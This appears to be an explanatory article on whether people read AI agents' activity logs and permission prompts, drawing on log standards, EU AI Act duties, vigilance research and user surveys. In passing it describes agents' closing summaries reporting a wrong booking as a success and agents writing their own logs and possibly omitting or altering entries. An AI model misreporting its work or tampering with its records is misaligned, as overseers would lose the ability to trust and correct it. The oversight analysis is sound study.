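# Do people read the activity logs of AI agents?

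## What an agent log records and who is expected to read it

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser, files, email or payments. The person or organisation it works for is its principal, and a principal who is an ordinary person is an end user. The software around the agent normally records each of its actions automatically in an activity log. The log serves as an audit trail if an organisation keeps it so that someone can later check who did what, when and with whose permission.

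Product designers, AI laboratories and lawmakers count these records as a means of human oversight. They reason that people delegate to an agent so that they don't have to watch every step, but can look at the record and correct any mistakes. This works only if someone opens the record, sees the problem and acts before the damage is irreversible. Direct evidence about agents is recent, and much of it concerns programmers, so some of the evidence has to come from research on older records, such as privacy policies, financial statements and security logs.

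### Four records of one task

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to a two-day meeting in Lisbon and to clear the newsletters out of her inbox. The agent searches her mail for the dates, compares fares on a booking site, fills in her details and pays. Then it archives 310 messages. It makes two mistakes. It takes the date from the first invitation and never opens a later message that moved the meeting a day earlier, so she will land when the meeting is half over. It also archives a notice that her landlord sent through a bulk-mail service and that looks like a newsletter.

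A job like this can leave four records:

| Record | When it appears | Who writes it | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt: a request to approve or refuse one action | Before the action | The surrounding software, filled in with the agent's proposal | The end user |
| Trace: what the interface shows of the plan, steps, stated reasons and screenshots | During the work, often afterwards too | The interface, partly from observed events and partly from the model's own text | The end user, if the product shows one |
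| Activity log | At each action | The surrounding software | The operator's staff; the end user only if the product allows it |
| Agent summary: the closing message | At the end | The agent | The end user |

Only the permission prompt reaches the traveller before the agent pays for a flight on the wrong date. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a booking agent should stop just before the purchase and display the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers and any restrictions. It suggests that a bare "shall I proceed?" may be too brief. The full prompt would show the flight date correctly, but she would still have to remember that the meeting had moved. She may get no prompt at all for the archiving, since it is easy to undo and a prompt for each of 310 messages would defeat the purpose of delegating.

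The trace records that the agent opened the first invitation. The later message is missing because the agent never opened it, and a record of actions has no entry for an action that should have happened but didn't. The activity log omits the message for the same reason. The log does include the landlord's notice, as one of 310 archive operations that look alike.

She will probably read the agent summary, since it is short and arrives in the conversation. But an agent that took its date from the wrong invitation will report the booking as a success. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish two risks in such summaries. The first is compression, where a concise result can hide the step where the decisive action occurred. They call the second substitution, where the system that acted also generates the explanation and the statement of confidence that justify the action.

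No single record suits everyone who might need one. According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need the detailed run with its errors, auditors need permissions and policy versions, and users need a clear account of the consequential actions and what they can still change. Someone else affected by an action may need only the part of the record that involves them and a way to get it corrected. In the example, that person could be a colleague whose message the agent archived and who has no access to any of the four records.

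### What a log looks like inside

Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, a documentation page for an agent that handles incidents in cloud services, gives a good picture of a log for professionals. The software records nine types of event, among them every tool call with its input and output, every call to the language model, handoffs between agents, and the user's own approvals and refusals. To read them, a person opens the log portal and writes queries in KQL (Kusto Query Language). The default query retrieves a different table from the one that holds the agent's actions, so the reader must first change it. This query then retrieves the approval decisions of the past thirty days:

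```
customEvents
| where name == "ApprovalDecision"
| where timestamp > ago(30d)
```

Role permissions determine who may run such a query. This is reasonable for the engineers who use the product, and the query language lets them count tool calls or follow one request from start to finish. It would be of little help to the traveller, even if she learned it, because she would need to know already what to search for, and no field in a log marks a message as one she would have wanted to keep.

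Agent logs have no adopted standard format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one in an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026, and the IETF's entry for that version lists it as an individual document with no place in the standards process. The current version dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Other people are working on the same problem, but the request for an IETF meeting titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* still lists the data model for records as outstanding work.

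Sharif specifies twelve mandatory fields for each record, including a unique number, the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The timing matters as evidence because a refusal logged beforehand supports the claim that a check stopped the action, whereas a record written afterwards can only document what happened.

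The records also form a chain. Record number N carries a fingerprint of the record before it:

$$\text{prev\_hash}(N) = \text{hex}(\text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\text{record}(N-1))))$$

JCS puts the earlier record into one fixed textual form, and SHA-256 computes a fingerprint from that text, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone later alters a single character of the earlier record, the stored fingerprint no longer matches. Someone who could also rewrite all the later records could repair the chain, so Sharif recommends keeping a closing fingerprint of the whole session in a separate system. The draft allows the agent to record its own actions at the two lowest of five trust levels, but Sharif treats these logs as weaker evidence because the agent could omit or alter entries. From the third level up, a separate component should write the log.

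All this protects the log's integrity but doesn't make it readable. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and allows only their fingerprints. In the draft's worked example, an agent transfers £500 in a session that lasts 1.21 seconds and produces six records. Those records show the amount and that a sanctions check came back clear, but not the payee's name. An operator who wants to keep the underlying data must store it separately and link it by record number. So a log could satisfy every rule in the draft without letting the payer see that the money went to the wrong person.

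### From record to oversight

Between a record and a corrected mistake lies a chain of five steps. Someone opens the record, attends to the relevant part, understands it, notices the problem and acts in time. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of catching a problem through the record is a product:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{attend} \mid \text{open}) \times P(\text{understand} \mid \text{attend}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{understand}) \times P(\text{act in time} \mid \text{notice})$$

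With an invented figure of 80% for every step, the product is about 33%. The formula also limits how many problems people can catch. If they open the log after one task in twenty, they can catch at most one problem in twenty, unless they tend to open it when something has gone wrong. They may well do that if they first learn of the problem some other way. The traveller might search the log for the landlord's notice after the landlord rings her, get through the first four steps without trouble, and find that the deadline in the notice has passed.

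Because the chain can break anywhere, "oversight" can refer to quite different things, and Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separate three of them. They watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects, and they defined:

- **Perceived oversight** as people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
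- **Behavioural oversight** as the observable actions by which people sought or evaluated evidence beyond the agent's initial output, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements, running extra tests or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** as success in identifying and correcting a defect that the researchers had put there on purpose. The measure has two values, resolved or unresolved.

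Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight do not always occur together. Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, often while rating their confidence at 4 or 5. The study concerned finished code, and reading a log is a somewhat different task, but the same definitions apply. A survey in which people report reading their agent's logs measures perceived oversight, and a count of clicks on a "show steps" button measures behavioural oversight. To measure effective oversight, a researcher needs a problem that is known independently of the reader, either a planted one or a real one discovered later.

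### The reader that designers assumed

Some of the first governance papers on language-model agents treated activity logs as a safeguard. In December 2023 Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which proposed making an agent's actions and reasoning legible to its user so that the user could notice trouble and intervene. Shavit and colleagues doubted that people would have time to go through activity logs at the necessary speed and scale, and suggested a second AI system as a monitor. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues published *Visibility into AI Agents*, which examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They were concerned more with governance and accountability in general than with the end user checking a booking.

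Public descriptions of agents since then have had much more to offer on recording than on what follows from it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artefacts, 46 of them research papers and the rest mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They coded what a reader could reconstruct from each:

| Function | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 |
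| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The second column makes the contrast smaller, because most artefacts did mention human review or rollback, though without enough detail to tell when the review happens or which effects someone can undo. The sample was hand-picked, one person did the primary coding, and a product may have controls that its public documents leave out. A research paper about tool use also has little reason to describe an appeals process. The numbers therefore support only the narrow conclusion that people who read about these systems can usually learn that a trace exists, but rarely how anyone would use it to stop or reverse an action. They don't measure the share of agents that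 lack checkpoints.

### Whom the EU AI Act gives the logs to

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses such as biometrics and hiring, and certain products already covered by EU safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider that put the system on the market and by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems.

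Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the system. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the provider must supply the system so that this person can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, detect anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in a legal analysis of the clause on automation bias, describe it as requiring providers to enable awareness. That is a modest demand, because a person can know about the bias and still have it, and the provisions on awareness and monitoring don't specify what share of problems the overseer must notice and stop.

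The EU AI Act also requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must report this and stop using it. A trade article, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that anyone knows how to retrieve the relevant system's logs.

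Under the Act, the expected readers are thus providers, deployers and their assigned overseers. Public authorities can also gain access, since Article 21, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to give a competent authority the logs on a reasoned request. When a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer tells them that the system is in use, but Article 26 gives them no right to the log itself. The traveller is not a deployer, because the definition included in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* leaves out anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. An agent that books her flight and tidies her inbox would not normally count as high-risk either.

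None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses, and Sharif's draft still gives that date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) don't change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. They do let the European Commission limit some of the requirements, including logging, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

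### What an unread log is still good for

A log that nobody routinely reads can still be worth keeping, most obviously for reconstructing what happened. Once the traveller knows that a message is missing, she or a support engineer can search the log for it and restore it. This is much easier than checking all 310 entries for a possible mistake, because the searcher knows what to look for. Reconstruction comes too late to prevent the original mistake, but it limits the damage and can help prevent another.

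Liability is another reason for organisations to keep logs. If she disputes the charge for the flight, a record of the prompt and her approval is evidence of who authorised what. It may well count against her, since it documents the operator's care and shows that she clicked "approve" on the wrong date. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log can be evidence within an accountability procedure but cannot replace the procedure, which needs someone with the power to question an action and require a remedy.

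Staff who configure or instruct an agent may also take more care if they expect that someone could check the log later. This deterrent effect doesn't require a regular reader, but staff must believe that someone might look, and it probably fades in an organisation where everyone knows that nobody does. A drawback is that detailed logs of an agent's work often record the people around it in detail too. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which record-keeping for accountability raised worries about surveillance and met resistance at work.

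## Why people skip or skim records: time, odds and attention

Someone who never opens her agent's log may be careless, or she may have judged correctly that reading it isn't worth her time. A reminder might help the careless user but would only waste the other's time. People who do read logs also miss problems. Psychologists have studied why since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, image searches and pop-up warnings, and some of their findings apply to agent logs better than others.

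### The cost of reading everything

The best-known estimate of what conscientious reading would cost concerns privacy policies. The US Federal Trade Commission had encouraged companies to publish such policies voluntarily, on the theory that customers would read them and favour the sites with better protection. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how long this would take if people actually did it. For one person, the calculation is

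$$T = R \times n$$

where *R* is the time to read one policy and *n* is the number of different sites the person visits in a year.

To estimate *R*, McDonald and Cranor counted the words in the policies of 75 of the most popular websites. The shortest had 144 words and the longest 7,669, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes ten minutes to read. The audience-measurement company Nielsen had only weekly and monthly counts of the sites people visit, so McDonald and Cranor multiplied the monthly count by twelve and cut the result by a little under 30% to allow for repeat visits, which gave 1,462 sites a year. Reading all of those sites' policies would take 244 hours a year (with a range of 181 to 304), or about 40 minutes a day.

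Few people read a policy word for word, so an online test with 212 participants measured skimming. Participants had to find the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines. This took about 6.3 minutes per policy, or 154 hours a year. Skimming therefore saves only about a third of the time it takes to read every word, and it answers a single easy question. When participants answered five questions about a policy, the median time was between 18 and 26 minutes.

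The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. Some sites share a policy, and a visitor who worries only about credit card theft can ignore sites that never ask for a card. But anyone who compared the policies of competing shops would need more time. Even a quarter of 244 hours is more than an hour a week. Cranor herself said in 2017 that she reads a lot of policies for her research but doesn't spend 244 hours a year on them (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

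Someone who runs ten agent tasks a day and spends four minutes on each log would also need 40 minutes a day, and more with each task she adds. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code, but the researchers still don't recommend checking everything, because "exhaustive review would forfeit the point of delegation". They argue that users need help recognising when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

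### When opening a log is worth it

Forty minutes a day might be well spent if the logs often revealed expensive mistakes. The value of opening one record is roughly

$$V = p \times q \times L - c$$

where *p* is the chance that the record contains a problem, *q* is the chance that the reader notices it and can still act, *L* is the loss she would avoid, and *c* is the cost of reading. The factor *q* covers everything in the chain from record to correction that comes after opening the record.

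Suppose that one session in 200 contains a problem, the reader would catch it in time with a probability of 0.3, and catching it saves $100. These figures are invented, but they aren't absurd for bookings and email. Opening the log then brings an expected benefit of

$$\frac{1}{200} \times 0.3 \times \$100 = \$0.15$$

Four minutes of reading at $30 an hour cost $2, so she loses $1.85 on average each time she reads a log. To break even, she would need an avoidable loss of about $1,333 or a problem in one of every fifteen sessions. She would lose money even if her time were worth much less. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure at a quarter of the average wage, or $4.48 an hour in 2008. At that rate, four minutes cost 30 cents, twice the expected benefit of 15 cents.

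The result changes if something tells her which logs to open. Imagine a filter that flags one session in 20 and keeps 90% of the problems. The chance that a flagged session contains a problem is then 0.9 × 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.09, and the expected benefit of opening it rises to $2.70, which is more than the $2 it costs. Over 1,000 sessions, the two habits compare as follows:

| | Reads every log | Reads only flagged logs |
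|---|---|---|
| Logs opened | 1,000 | 50 |
| Problems in those logs | 5 | 4.5 |
| Problems caught in time | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Loss avoided | $150 | $135 |
| Cost of reading | $2,000 | $100 |

She misses a tenth of the problems she would otherwise have caught, but does 95% less reading. Real filters would need to be tested to see whether they perform this well. If a filter kept only half of the problems, the benefit would fall to $1.50 per flagged log, which is less than the cost of reading it.

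The formula omits several things, most of which make reading more valuable than it appears. One is harm to other people, since the formula includes only the reader's own loss. If the agent archives a colleague's message or sends a client's address to the wrong person, the colleague or client may be the one harmed, so a user who reads the log only when she expects to benefit will read it less than they would want.

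She also doesn't know *p*. If problems occur in one session in 200, there is a 78% chance that her first 50 sessions contain none, and she might conclude that the agent never makes mistakes. If she doesn't open the logs, she can't tell whether the agent makes no mistakes or she has missed them.

Finally, reading a log can help prevent later mistakes. If the traveller in the Lisbon example discovers that her agent stopped at the first invitation, she can tell it to look for later changes, which lowers the risk on every future trip. She therefore has good reason to read the first few logs of a new kind of task, even if she ignores most of the later ones. Tasks with a large possible loss, such as a transfer of several thousand dollars, can be worth checking every time.

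### Long watches

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a reader's chance of noticing a problem depends on how long she has been looking and how often problems appear.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known test, people had to watch a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and report when it occasionally took a double step. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found a robust drop in detections after the first half hour. An interruption such as a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or eliminate the drop, as could feedback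 on performance, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

Psychologists call this drop in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Its size varies with the task, but *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes. Programmers who review a coding agent's work can also catch a smaller share of its mistakes as a session goes on.

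Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell a target from everything else (her sensitivity) and how much evidence she needs before she reports one (her criterion). Many experiments of the 1960s and 1970s suggested that observers mainly adopt a stricter criterion and stop reporting doubtful cases. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity falls as well, with an average effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged this result. Many of the experiments produced so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to estimate, and observers may stop paying attention for part of the session.

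The right remedy depends on why a reader fails to flag bad entries. A clearer display helps someone who can no longer tell good entries from bad ones, and an easy way to report a suspicion helps someone who has become reluctant to raise doubts. Neither helps much if the reader's mind has wandered.

These findings probably do not apply directly to logs, because many vigilance experiments used signals that vanished after a moment. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, a leading vigilance researcher, concluded in the 1970s that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. A finished log stays in view, so its reader can take a break and scroll back. The vigilance decrement matters more for someone who watches an agent's trace scroll past and is supposed to interrupt the agent.

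### Rare faults

When an agent works well, almost every entry in its logs is fine, which makes the remaining faults harder to find, even for a reader who isn't tired. The evidence comes from visual search experiments that imitate airport baggage screening. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

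In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 but gave half of the participants a key to reverse their previous answer. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent".

| Experiment | Displays with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
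| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction possible | 50% | 10% |
| | 10% | 19% |
| | 2% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, correction possible | 50% | 4% |
| | 10% | 10% |
| | 2% | 10% |

When people could correct themselves, the remaining differences between common and rare targets were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that many misses happen because, after a long run of empty displays, people press "absent" before they can stop themselves, although they have seen the target. People also responded about a quarter of a second faster just before a miss than just before a hit. The experiment was small, with ten people in each group and only 20 targets per person in the rarest condition, so it can't rule out a moderate effect of rarity on what people perceive.

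How far this applies to logs probably depends on how people read them. Participants took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Skimming 310 archive entries resembles the laboratory task, while spending a minute on a single payment is more like reading an X-ray. That slower reader can also go back to an earlier entry, although this helps only if the action can still be reversed.

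People seem to miss extremely rare items even more often. Mitroff later studied people who played a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) describes the relationship between frequency and detection as logarithmic. Detection depends on how often each particular item appears, which could be a problem for readers of agent logs. Something may go wrong in one session in 200, but that figure includes wrong dates, wrong recipients, duplicate payments and many other faults, each of which is much rarer.

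The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, which was to insert bursts of displays with many targets and give feedback on them, but it also produced more false alarms.

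In the worked example, *q* is therefore probably different in the two columns of the table. Someone who reads every log finds a problem in 0.5% of them, and someone who reads only flagged logs finds one in 9%. If the results of the search experiments apply here, the second reader will also miss a smaller share of the problems in the logs she reads, so the example may understate the value of a good filter.

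### Repeated warnings

The problem with permission prompts is that users see nearly the same message again and again. People pay less attention to a message they have seen many times without consequence, an effect called habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), first with a brain scanner and then on people's own phones.

In the laboratory, 15 people lay in the scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. These included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed, for example with a red background, a warning symbol or a small movement. To keep participants engaged, the researchers asked them to rate how serious each warning was.

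People fixed their eyes on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in brain areas that process visual information also fell with repetition. Both measures partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Attention fell less for warnings that changed their appearance.

Looking less at a familiar message may be harmless if people still respond to it correctly, so the field experiment measured how they responded. For 15 weekdays, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had set up but presented as someone else's. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as "Delete your photos" and "Charge purchases to your credit card". They knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too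 many apps with these permissions.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who saw the same warning each time and 76% among those who saw a warning whose appearance kept changing. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than an agent might generate in an hour. More than a third of the warnings concerned a forbidden permission, so the rarity of such warnings can't explain the decline.

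Some of the decline may have been reasonable, since the apps were safe and students who installed a risky-looking one presumably noticed that nothing bad happened. Some students may also have grown tired of the study. But neither explanation accounts for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, because only the look of the warnings differed. Changing the design therefore helps, but it didn't prevent an 11-point drop in three weeks, and the experiment doesn't show what happens after a year.

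In more recent experiments, described in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, people took longer to pay when they were shown a warning. The extra time is useful only if people use it to check the payment.

### What happens as agents improve

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this kind of research to AI agents. While pursuing her own goal, a user has to approve the agent's steps, judge whether they are safe and follow plans and tool calls that arrive faster than she can read them. The paper describes "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving prompts but stop paying close attention to them.

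They also draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. In the formula, a better agent lowers *p*, which makes reading less worthwhile, and over time it may also lower *q*. A better agent may still be safer overall, because it makes fewer mistakes. If errors fall by 90% and the catch rate falls by half, the number of errors that get through can still fall sharply. But human review contributes less and less to safety, and a company that lets its agent make larger payments because "someone checks the log" may be relying on a check that no longer works.

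Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that richer audit logs and better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that people rarely examine every detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface fully removes the fatigue of a long session. They therefore also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and stop rewarding sheer output. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from users' own accounts. The claim that overseeing agents wears down the overseer's skills is plausible, but establishing it would require long-term measurements of agent users.

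### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Legal scholars made a similar argument well before AI agents existed. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined laws that require a lender, doctor or seller to give people standard information to help them choose better. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They concluded from the empirical literature that these laws generally fail to achieve their goals, and that better drafting wouldn't fix them because the failure is inherent in mandated disclosure.

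Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a disclosure law, like the chain from record to correction, works only if every step succeeds. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and the recipient must be able to use it. In their view, all three rarely succeed together. They also think these laws rest on false ideas about how people live and make decisions.

The number of disclosures is also a problem. Any one of them might be manageable, just as one privacy policy takes only ten minutes to read, but together they take up much of the day. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their later book, recounts the book's description of a day in the life of a man who reads every disclosure. He has to pause the morning news to catch the fine print in a commercial, and breakfast is slow because there is so much to read.

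Ben-Shahar (2014) argues in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure fails, is beyond repair and sometimes leaves people worse off. For example, it can crowd out better regulation. Similarly, a lawmaker who has required logs for AI agents may feel less need to limit what an agent may do without asking. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for something that would reduce them.

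The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the two scholars ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had earlier argued in their book *Full Disclosure* that information changes behaviour when it fits into the way people already make decisions. A standard example is the hygiene grade that restaurants in some American cities must display at the entrance. Reading the letter takes a second, compared with ten minutes for a privacy policy, and diners see it while they can still eat somewhere else. An inspector has already examined the kitchen for them. The grade also gives the restaurant a reason to clean up even if many diners ignore it. Researchers disagree about how much illness such grades prevent.

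The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to standard, pre-packaged information as a general remedy, not to the idea that information can help people decide. Their objection applies less to an agent log, which is about the user's own task. In other ways, though, a log resembles the hygiene grade even less than a privacy policy does, because it can be just as long as the policy and it arrives after the agent has acted.

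A permission prompt is much more like a restaurant grade than a log is, since it is short and appears at the moment of choice. But the warnings that Vance and colleagues showed students also appeared at the moment of choice, and after three weeks of unchanging warnings the students installed 45% of the risky apps despite clear instructions not to. Restaurant grades vary and a diner sees only a few a week, whereas a person who approves dozens of similar prompts in an afternoon has much less reason to expect the next one to be different.

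## What people say they read: surveys and interviews

The easiest way to find out whether people read a record is to ask them. Pollsters have asked about privacy policies for years, and researchers have recently asked users of AI agents similar questions. The answers are good evidence of people's habits, reasons and wishes, but weaker evidence of actual reading, because nobody checks them and people may misremember or want to sound careful.

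### Privacy policies

The newest large survey is the *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). In it, 69% of respondents said they always or often agree to a privacy policy without reading most or all of it, although 93% called protecting their personal information important. OAIC surveyed a representative sample of 1,504 adults in March 2026, mostly online.

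A larger American survey, by the Pew Research Center, produced a lower figure. In *How Americans View Data Privacy*, McClain, Faverio and colleagues (2023) asked 5,101 adults: "How often do you click 'agree' right away, without reading what these policies say?" 31% answered "always or almost always" and 26% "often" (56% combined, after rounding). Another 22% said "sometimes", and 18% said "rarely" or "never".

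Australians aren't necessarily less careful, because the two surveys asked different questions. Someone who reads the first paragraph and then clicks has agreed without reading most of the policy, so she belongs in the Australian 69%, but she could truthfully tell the American pollsters that she had read something. Asking how often people read policies, instead of how often they skip them, seems to matter less. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 9% said they always read a policy before agreeing to it and 13% said they often do. The total of 22% is close to the 18% who said four years later that they rarely or never skip one.

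Even these modest claims are probably too high. According to Dark Reading's *Americans Fed Up With Lack of Data Privacy*, Pew's Lee Rainie called the share who claimed in 2019 to read policies all the way through a "high-water mark", because Pew doesn't fact-check the answers. People who say they skip policies are more believable than people who say they read them, since few would pretend to be careless. So the 56% who admitted skipping is more likely too low than too high.

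People who worry about their data skip privacy policies almost as often as everyone else. Among Americans very concerned about how companies use their data, 52% usually agreed without reading, compared with 58% of those with little or no concern. And 68% of college graduates usually skipped the policy, compared with 45% of people with a high-school education or less, so difficulty with reading can't be the main explanation either. Graduates may come across more policies or be more willing to admit that they ignore them.

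A better explanation is that people don't expect reading to change anything. In the American survey, 69% described privacy policies as just something to get past to use a product. Queensland's information commissioner's office (OIC Queensland, 2026) notes that Australians who skip policies are also more likely to feel that consent is rarely or never a real choice. The survey doesn't show which comes first, but it makes sense not to study terms you have to accept anyway. Users could likewise see no point in reading an agent's log if it arrives after a payment they can't reverse.

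### What programmers say about permission requests

The most detailed survey of agent users so far is about programmers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The interviewees used tools such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Eight survey respondents had not noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 people for the questions about such requests:

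| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| They focus on the command or the title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| They want persistent information or audit logs | 57.9% |

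The first five rows add up to 159%, so many people must have chosen more than one answer. Someone can read an unfamiliar request carefully and approve the next ten by default. The 47.7% is the share of people who say they read requests, and the share of requests they actually read could be much smaller.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming to read the requests carefully. Perhaps they meant that they check the file name and the command. Similarly, 73.0% of the full sample believed they fully understood what their agent does, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents do what they claim to be doing. The interviewees had to explain the agent's behaviour in their own words instead of ticking a box, and almost half described their understanding as partial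 or absent.

The interviews are more useful for understanding people's reasons. One practitioner said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The same person had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". This is what habituation feels like, and it fits the falling rejection rates that Vance and colleagues measured. Another interviewee complained that an agent saves little time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

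People try to save their attention for requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it only works if dangerous requests look dangerous. The request from the traveller's agent would not, because it would ask to pay for a flight to Lisbon, as she expected.

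Salerno and colleagues warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If a system infers from a tired user's clicks that she prefers to approve deletions, it will stop asking her about them. The warning matters because users approve most requests. The paper cites an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code.

### Wanting a log and reading one

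Of the 107 respondents, 62 wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45 (42.1%) said they sometimes skip the reasoning an agent already shows them, because of time, fatigue or too much information. The totals alone don't show that people ask for records they won't read, because 62 and 45 add up to exactly 107 and the two groups could have no members in common.

A third figure seems to point the other way, since 67.0% of the full sample said they check the reasoning trace, the logs or the agent's trajectory (the sequence of steps it took). But that answer combines three kinds of record and doesn't show how often people check them. A developer who opened a log once last month, after something broke, could truthfully choose it.

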